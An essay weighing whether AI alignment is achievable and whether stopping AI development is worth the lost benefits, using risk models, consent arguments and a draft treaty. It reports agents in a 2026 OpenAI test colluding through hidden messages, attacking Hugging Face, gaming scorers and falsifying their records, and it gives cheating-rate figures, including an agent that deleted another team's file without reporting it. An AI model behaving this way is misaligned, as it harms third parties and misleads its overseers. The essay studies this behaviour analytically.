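In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gathers limits from several fields to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Part of his case is about what "control" means. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. The AI could brake at once, even in the middle of a highway. It could pull over at the first safe place, or guess that the passenger wants a restroom and drive to a rest stop. It could also ignore orders and stop at a gym because the passenger needs the exercise. An AI that does more to protect people from their own careless orders also makes more decisions for them.

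He also offers the paradox that an AI that must follow every order cannot follow the order "disobey", because it would have to obey in order to disobey.

The paradox shows that perfect obedience makes no sense, but nobody needs an AI that can handle that order. The car is a better example because it shows that even a one-word instruction has several reasonable readings. Still, a car that pulls over at the first safe place seems under control in any sense a passenger would care about.

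Yampolskiy adds that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. He is right, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at the plans because it would violate the conservation of energy, a law that has survived many tests. To reject every possible design for aligned AI, somebody would need a comparable law, and nobody has found one.

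### Why trained networks are harder to check than a pump

The pump example doesn't prove the optimists right, though, because its safety property is a single inequality (dose ≤ 10 milligrams), and there is no agreed formula for "reliably does what its developers and users intend". Such a formula would have to cover anything a user might type, any reply, and the consequences of acting on it. Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, such as that tiny changes to a picture won't change the label a small network gives it, but this is far from proving that a network has good intentions.

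Proving that a language model is aligned is difficult because nobody can write down the property to prove, and because the network consists of billions of numbers with no human design for a proof to follow. Halting is hardly a problem, because the model produces each piece of text with a limited amount of arithmetic and so each step always finishes.

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks the missing definition is a lasting disadvantage. In *ASI existential risk*, he contrasts alignment with the goal of understanding reality as deeply as possible. Reality is a clear target, whereas people disagree about where an AI's guardrails should be and keep moving them. He concludes that unrestricted AI is intrinsically easier to build than aligned AI. He also doubts that aligning a model would remove the danger, because other people can undo the alignment. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that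 a few hundred dollars of retraining made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. If Nielsen is right, there could be a case for stopping even after researchers had solved alignment.

But a moving target is not necessarily impossible to hit. Imagine a table that lists every conversation an AI could have, up to some length, next to a reply that its developers would approve of if they understood all the consequences. A program that read its replies off this table would be aligned in every conversation the table covers. Nobody could write the table and no computer could store it, but as long as every conversation has some acceptable reply, an aligned program exists in the mathematical sense. The practical problem is to find an aligned program that fits on a real computer, and to know that it is aligned.

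Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that alignment is possible in principle. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, they call the current approach a dead end for alignment and think success would take a much stronger understanding and different formal tools. Yampolskiy is therefore unusual even among very worried people, and most of the dispute is about whether there is enough time to solve alignment and whether a solution could be confirmed.

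### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure so far helped change Amodei's mind about speed. It happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research then sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. There they studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

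OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They divided the work, and some ruined their own runs to gather information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts.

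Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would check how they got them. They spent days trying to fool this check, which didn't exist, so they gained nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some of the causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had also reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run.

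One company's mistakes can't show that alignment is impossible in principle. The incident does offer evidence both for and against the view that it can be solved in time. Impossible tasks and badly designed rewards are ordinary engineering faults, and OpenAI has since changed its training and tightened its security. But researchers have known about this kind of cheating for at least a decade. OpenAI itself illustrates it with an old boat-racing program that went round collecting points instead of finishing the race. It is discouraging that a leading company still couldn't prevent the problem in 2026, when harder problems are still to come.

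The incident has most to do with confirmation. An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize what was going on. The alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR's investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

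The investigators did have the great advantage of being able to read the agents' reasoning, in which the agents planned their cheating quite openly. Greenblatt (2026), who took part for Redwood, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An AI that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to investigate.

### How often models cheat

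A single incident doesn't show how common such behavior is. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

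| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between models support optimism about alignment, because they suggest that cheating is not an unavoidable product of current methods. One model cheated in under 1% of runs and another in over 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5's rate of 14.1% is well outside that range.

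If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of ordinary tasks and people gave it a million a day, it would still cheat 8,000 times a day. Nearly all of those cases would be trivial, but Faisal also mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

A falling rate can also mean that models are cheating in ways that testers miss. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode. With no instruction about cheating, the cheating rate was 33.0%. A warning with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure cut it to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The methods also shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's own infrastructure. How much cheating testers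 find seems to depend a great deal on how hard they look, since the American standards agency NIST had earlier found it in just 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a well-known set of hacking tasks.

Asking the models doesn't solve this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different.

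### Learning the answer too late

Better tests would help, but there is a limit to what any number of them can show. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests it is given. Statisticians can then be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of tests), but only in situations like those tested. Testers can't safely give an AI real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to use simulated ones.

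Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI who earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, bases his case for a pause on this kind of uncertainty. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This rough figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

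Irving's 50% estimate is weaker than his point about timing, because it rests on unsettled arguments and somebody just as unsure might say 10%. The point about timing doesn't depend on the estimate. Waiting for decisive evidence is useless if it appears only once an AI is strong enough to take over, because nobody could act on it. But if evidence from weaker models carries over to stronger ones, people can learn something by waiting and watching while mistakes still do little harm. OpenAI takes this more hopeful view of the July incident when it calls it a "warning shot".

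### The case that ordinary progress will be enough

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

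Much of the optimism comes from language models. In 2019 Bengio, Russell and LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. AI at the time learned mostly by trial and error, and people had to define success for it. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which often discusses what is fair, cruel or rude. Most of today's models can explain why an agent shouldn't delete another team's files. So developers may only need to get a model to act on what it already understands, rather than write a formula for human values.

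The July agents failed at that last step, since they attacked Hugging Face after recognizing that doing so wasn't part of their task. Alignment is easier when a model understands what people want, but that understanding doesn't ensure that the model will act on it.

Optimists also expect each generation of AI to help control the next. People would use models they trust to check slightly stronger ones, then use those to check stronger ones still. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, alignment survives ten steps about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Developers could improve these odds by repairing steps that went wrong, but only if they detected the failures.

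*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the research website Alignment Forum, gives a more guarded estimate. It compares the effort required with past projects and suggests that alignment is probably harder than developing the steam engine but easier than the Apollo program. Its guess is that researchers have done 10–20% of the work and are not on track to finish in time. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

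A rough calculation shows how much the time needed to solve alignment depends on the growth rate of research. If the work is 15% done and the amount completed grows by 25% a year, researchers would finish in about eight and a half years. If it grows by 50% a year, they would finish in under five. Both times fall within Irving's range of two to ten years, so on these assumptions nobody can tell whether alignment can be solved in time without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

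Amodei is hopeful because researchers finally have something worth studying. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that researchers could spend decades learning from these models, but they conclude that if companies had to build powerful models so that people could study alignment, they have now done so and can stop.

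That is a good reply to anyone who says that alignment research requires ever stronger models. Amodei could answer that some problems appear only in stronger models, just as large-scale cooperation among agents hardly existed in 2023. But if he is right, today's models may not reveal the problems that matter most in superintelligence, and Irving has more reason to worry about learning too late.

### What would change people's minds

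The evidence so far has settled little, partly because both sides could have expected most of it. A finding changes people's estimates a lot only if one side expects it and the other doesn't. For example, using made-up numbers, someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment will fail. They would have put the chance of something like the July incident at 90% if alignment is going to fail and 60% if it isn't, because ordinary bugs can cause such incidents too. After the incident, Bayes' rule raises their estimate of failure to 60%. Then cheating rates fall. They would have given that a 90% chance if alignment is going well and 70% if models are only getting better at passing tests, so their estimate of failure drops to 54%.

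Showing that alignment is impossible in principle would require a proof. The proof would have to use a definition of alignment that developers accept and assumptions that hold for any AI anyone could build. It would also have to rule out alignment that is merely good enough, which the computability proofs don't attempt to do.

Optimists should become more worried if models' cheating stops falling while companies work harder to prevent it, or if it falls in tests but not in everyday use. Companies could check for a gap between tests and everyday use by comparing test results with records of real work. It would be worse still if a method that had worked for several generations of models suddenly failed on the next one, because optimists are relying on lessons from weaker models to carry over to stronger ones.

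Yudkowsky and Soares come close to naming a finding that would count against them. They say nobody knows exactly why Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened its users, or what was going on inside it. If researchers could explain such behavior from a model's weights, and then predict how a new model would misbehave before anyone ran it, they would have much of the understanding Yudkowsky and Soares think is missing.

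A blind audit would probably be the most informative experiment. One team takes 20 copies of a model and secretly trains a harmful goal into some of them. A second team then tries to identify which ones. Guessing by coin toss would classify all 20 correctly about once in a million attempts. If auditors kept succeeding as the models became more capable than the auditors, there would be less reason to fear that the answers will come too late. If they kept failing, developers would have little basis for calling any model aligned, however well it behaved. A failure would be more informative than a success, because a goal planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

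## Weighing the lost benefits against the risk

Even if everyone accepted the auditors' estimate of the chance that alignment fails, people could still disagree about stopping, because they would also have to decide how much risk the benefits are worth. That judgment is premise 4 of the argument for stopping, and a little algebra shows what it depends on.

### The simplest comparison

Let V₀ be the value of a future without superintelligence, V₁ the value of a future with aligned superintelligence, and p the chance that building superintelligence ends in a catastrophe, which counts as zero. People who abstain get V₀. People who build get V₁ with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so on average they get (1 − p)V₁. Abstaining is better when V₀ is larger than (1 − p)V₁, which rearranges to:

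p > 1 − V₀/V₁

If aligned superintelligence would make the future twice as good, the threshold is 50%, so people should build it even at a 49% risk of losing everything. If it would make the future only a tenth better, the threshold is about 9% (1 − 1/1.1).

Two people who both put the risk at 20% can therefore reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about AI safety. Dalrymple's 5–8% is below both thresholds and MIRI's 90% is above both, but for most estimates in between, the answer depends on the ratio V₁/V₀. Irving's estimate of about 50% would be at the threshold if V₁ were twice V₀. Much of the disagreement over stopping is about this ratio, even when people argue as if it were about p. In his reply to Joy, Max More was unusually open about how much weight he gave the benefits.

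V₀ is the value of the future without superintelligence, not of today's world. It includes the medicine and economic growth that people would get anyway, the other dangers they would face, and any harm from enforcing a ban. If enforcement reduced V₀ by a tenth, the 50% threshold would rise to 55%. The 50% threshold also assumes that the catastrophe has a value of zero. If the catastrophe were as bad as V₀ is good, because people survived in misery, the threshold would fall to 33%.

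### What wealth and longer life are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his example, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate. Each year of running it also brings a 1% or 2% chance of human extinction, figures he calls "completely made up".

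A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, by the usual estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. At a 1% risk, the expected loss from one more year of AI is about 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the AI is worth having. As people get richer, life becomes worth more compared with extra consumption, and they should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12% from the start, which exceeds the gain, so they should never switch it on.

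How quickly people reach that point depends on how fast the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. When γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years.

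In Jones's second model, people take the whole extinction risk at once. In return, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
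|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

These thresholds are of the same kind as 1 − V₀/V₁. A threshold of 4.9% means V₁ is only about 5% higher than V₀, and 93.4% means it is about 15 times as high. With γ at 2, an average American today has a well-being of 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. So even infinite wealth can improve a year of life by no more than a sixth, and ordinary growth would bring part of that improvement anyway.

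The value of longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because a second century of life is worth as much as the first. So for people who are already comfortable, the case for taking a large risk has to rest mostly on medicine. Jones points out that poor people could reasonably accept more risk for wealth, since they have more to gain from it.

In his results, giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, however, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too.

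Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he says many people would disagree. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to include pauses. After he corrected a coding error in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

### The price of waiting a year

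Waiting costs lives if aligned superintelligence would have saved them. Suppose a fraction m of the people now alive die each year, and a year of safety research lowers the risk from p to p′. If companies build superintelligence now, a share 1 − p of these people live to benefit. If companies wait a year, the share is (1 − m)(1 − p′). Waiting is better when:

p − p′ > m(1 − p′)

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the yearly death rate at 0.75%, or about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this kind of improvement would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years.

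The inequality assumes that aligned AI would end natural death as soon as it arrived. It also leaves out the value of the extra year of ordinary life that everyone gets by waiting. Both make delay look worse than it is. But the inequality also leaves out the illness and poverty that AI might have relieved during that year, which has the opposite effect.

The required improvement gets smaller as the danger grows. At a risk of 80% it is only 0.15 points, because most of the people whom AI would have saved from natural death would die in the catastrophe instead. Yudkowsky and Soares make the extreme version of this argument when they answer the objection that people will die because of a delay. They reply that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people".

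### Bostrom's case for hurrying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that reducing the risk of human extinction should come first. He now argues that people alive today have good reason to accept a great deal of risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

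He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that with superintelligence people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then gives people more expected years of life than never building it, unless the risk of annihilation is above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

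The 97% threshold depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years at 3% annually, a common assumption in economics, which lowers the threshold to about 44%. The threshold rises again if he assumes that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer.

Bostrom focuses on when to build advanced AI. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, he finds that people should wait only eight months. If it starts at 50%, they should wait about nine years. Waits of decades make sense only when the risk is very high and falls slowly, and MIRI believes both are true. If the risk starts at 95–99% and research removes a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, his figures support waiting between 14 and 36 years, even without discounting.

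Part of his hurry comes from a simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years, he has 2.5% of them die every year, starting now. The actual rate is 0.75%, because most people alive today are far from old age. With the actual rate and the inequality above, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about ten years. (The true figure is a little lower, because today's population would age during the wait.)

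| What people want to protect | Yearly chance of losing it anyway | AI risk at which they should stop waiting | Wait, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, with the actual death rate | 0.75% | 7% | 10 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

The background danger in the last row is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization first. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for this. Binder (2021) uses the same figure in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and also assumes that the AI risk falls by 10% a year. Binder points out that people who care mostly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. How much they will accept also differs between individuals, since someone who is 85 or seriously ill has much less time to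 wait than a healthy student.

Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. This makes sense if a laboratory can hold such a system securely, but OpenAI's failure to contain much weaker agents in the July incident is a reason to doubt that. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for speeding up, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

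### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately leaves out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he included them and showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. That reduction in risk would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

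The two papers don't contradict each other, because their assessments include different people. Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future people when the whole future is at stake is a glaring moral omission, and this seems right. Parents already take future people into account when they make sacrifices for grandchildren they will never meet.

Counting future people doesn't support giving up superintelligence forever, though. If aligned superintelligence would make a billion-year future vastly better, V₁/V₀ is enormous, and it would be terrible either to never build it or to rush. Rushing would put that same future at risk, while a delay would use up very little of it. Someone who reasons this way should want to wait a long time and then build it.

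Carlsmith warns that advocates of restraint sometimes make a related mistake. They write as though a pause were worthwhile however small the risk from AI, even at 1%, and should last until somebody has something like a proof of safety. But the background dangers continue during a pause, so at some point another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

### When waiting buys no safety

If nobody can ever solve alignment, p′ equals p and the left side of the inequality is zero, so no delay, however short, can be justified by making AI safer. The only choices are to abstain for good or accept the risk. In Bostrom's figures for the case of no safety progress, the best choice is always either to launch at once or never to launch. Without discounting, the best choice is to launch at a 95% risk and never to launch at 99%. With a 3% discount rate, it is to launch at 20% and never to launch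 at 50%.

V₁/V₀ alone can't settle the literal version of the conditional case, though it seems to be the only factor left, because V₁ is the value of a future with *aligned* superintelligence. If alignment is impossible, people can get that future only by luck. Otherwise, the best they can get is an unaligned superintelligence that happens not to destroy them, and it might still cure diseases or might simply ignore them. If that future is no better than V₀, the gamble is a bad one at any risk above zero, because people would be risking everything for no gain.

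Taken literally, the claim that advanced AI should be stopped if it cannot be made safe is stronger than it first looks, although almost nobody can establish that it cannot be made safe. Anyone who wants to build it anyway despite the risk has to explain why an AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend would still do them so much good.

If researchers only need more time, the risk falls as they work, and waiting can be worth the lost benefits. But if nobody can confirm that an AI is aligned, the risk may fall without anyone knowing, and people could as easily wait too long as not long enough.

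### Whether a pause could become permanent

The case for waiting assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from November 30, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that they may not, and that never building it would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this view, AI advances because chips improve and investors keep putting in more money. Chips improve over the long run, but investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, and investors are easily scared off. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply.

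Bostrom describes another way a pause could keep being extended. The body in charge might put off the launch each time the date came, like a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps balking at the edge. Its members may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single international body with wide discretion over timing.

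Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again.

The model can show how likely a permanent stop would have to be before it ruined the case for a pause. Suppose a pause would lower the risk from 20% to 10%, but has a chance q of never ending, in which case people get V₀. Ignoring deaths during the pause, it is better than building now when:

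(1 − q)(1 − p′)V₁ + qV₀ > (1 − p)V₁

If V₁ is twice V₀, the pause is worthwhile as long as q is below 25%. If V₁ is ten times V₀, q has to be below 12.5%. So the worry that a pause could become permanent deserves an answer, especially when it comes from people who expect the most from superintelligence. But a pause that makes AI much safer is still worthwhile if the chance of permanence is small.

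An AI winter would also be unlikely to stop AI permanently. Even in wolajacy's account, chips would keep improving, so restarting would become cheaper every year. Bostrom lists this as a danger of pausing, since years of better chips could make progress explosive once it resumed. A winter could come first and explosive progress later, but in that case the technology would only have been delayed.

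The slogan "if no one builds it, everyone dies", which Bostrom and wolajacy both use in some form, also obscures the large difference between everyone now alive dying and humanity going extinct. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die over the coming decades, but their children and grandchildren will carry on, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so. People concerned only with their own lifespan may not care about this difference, but most people do.

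### Keeping the benefits with narrower AI

If people could get most of the benefits some other way, they would lose much less by abstaining. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the best-known proposal of this kind in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He proposes that people not build superintelligence and keep AI as a human tool. As Carlsmith describes the plan, developers would build only AI that lacks at least one of generality, autonomy and high capability.

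Aguirre hopes for "all of the benefits without the risks", but his proposal doesn't need to achieve that much. In the simplest model, narrower AI raises V₀. Suppose aligned superintelligence would make the future twice as good. If narrower AI could provide half of that gain, the risk needed to justify abstaining would fall from 50% to 25%. If it could provide four-fifths, the required risk would be 10%, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would be enough.

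Medicine matters most here, because in Jones's model longer life justifies most of the risk. Tools like AlphaFold already help researchers, but Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people around the world. A superintelligence's first treatments would face much of the same delay unless people were willing to skip the trials. In his models, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence arrives, so they exaggerate its early advantage over narrower tools.

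Better medicine would also reduce the number of deaths during a delay. If tools halved the death rate, a year's delay would need to lower a 20% risk by only 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. In Bostrom's more dramatic example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to live another 50 years, and it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for that long. Fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today.

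Carlsmith suspects that people would give up more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes, and he is probably right. Some of the largest benefits people expect, such as having AI run whole research programs and combine ideas from distant fields, depend on the generality and autonomy that Aguirre would restrict. These restrictions would also be hard to maintain, because a developer can turn a capable general chatbot into an agent by giving it a computer and letting it choose its next steps.

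Yudkowsky and Soares favor narrower AI too, along with gene therapy and cancer vaccines. For people who would die before the cures arrived, they recommend preserving the brain until doctors can revive the patient. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so preservation is better than a gamble on superintelligence only if that gamble is nearly hopeless. They think it is, but someone who puts p at 20% has no reason to agree.

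### Risking other people's lives

All these calculations add up gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families put in severe danger for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families either. In *Why I'm Scared About AI*, the blogger jefftk (2026) compares AI companies to builders who have "strapped us into" an unfinished airplane and are accelerating toward the edge of a canyon.

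The objection is that a few people have no right to impose such a risk on everyone else, even if the expected benefits are larger. It doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of V₁/V₀, and it gets stronger when the people taking the risk value things that others don't. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Someone who thought such a cosmos was worth a thousand times V₀ would accept a risk of extinction of up to 99.9%. People who don't share those values would have no reason to accept that conclusion, even though the arithmetic is correct.

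Defenders of building superintelligence can reply that abstaining can also harm people who didn't agree to it. A cancer patient who is willing to take the gamble can't take it alone, and may die because other people refused. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and comfortable people may find it easier to refuse the risk. If every policy needed everyone's consent, neither building nor banning superintelligence would be allowed.

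This reply is right that unanimity is too much to ask, but the two cases still aren't equal. The patient is already dying of cancer, whereas a company that builds a dangerous AI creates a new threat to people who would otherwise have lived. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and the law usually treats it as worse too.

People accept some risks that others impose on them. An airliner could crash into a house whose owner never agreed to the flight. Airlines are allowed to fly anyway because the danger to people on the ground is tiny, most people benefit from air travel, and public authorities enforce the safety rules. A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is far too large to meet the first of these conditions. Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that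 it should be illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear standards.

The consent objection therefore rules out letting a company decide how large a risk the public should run, even if the company's calculations are honest. The objection would lose much of its force if a legislature or a citizens' assembly accepted some level of danger on everyone's behalf, as either could. So far, the American public seems unwilling to accept such a risk, judging by the Future of Life Institute's poll.

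## Whether AI development can be stopped

A legislature that found the danger unacceptable could stop companies in its own country from developing advanced AI. Premise 5 of the argument for stopping requires a wider halt, because an unaligned superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. The halt would have to bind every country able to build one, and governments that distrust each other would need a way to check that the others were complying. Amodei calls this infeasible.

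### The most detailed plan

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a full draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition and each hold a veto. A technical body under them would coordinate inspections, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

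The draft limits training by the amount of arithmetic it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. People could go on using such models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They also want to leave a margin for better algorithms. Countries have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great naval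 powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A second limit, on hardware, would require any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. It would take those chips about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone under the hardware limit would find it hard to break the training limit.

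Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would watch power use and network traffic, and could rerun declared work to check whether the owner had described it honestly. They could also use slow cables between chips to prevent training while still allowing finished models to run, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

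The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and work on better AI chips. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications stay legal. Officials would interview researchers and track where people who used to work on banned topics are employed. Whistleblowers could claim asylum in another member country.

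A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The accuser could then request an inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. If that failed, the next step would be sanctions, and the last resort would be cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. Countries that never joined could also be targets.

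These surprise inspections need the consent of the whole governing council. The United States and China, where inspections matter most, both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of a secret site on its own soil. Each could still learn about the other's sites from satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and a refusal would be suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence than what inspectors could find on a visit.

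The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the remaining members could still strike if it tried to build superintelligence. Members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success and broadly agreed on which methods work. The plan is therefore a conditional pause, though it could last for decades.

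### Why chips are the point of control

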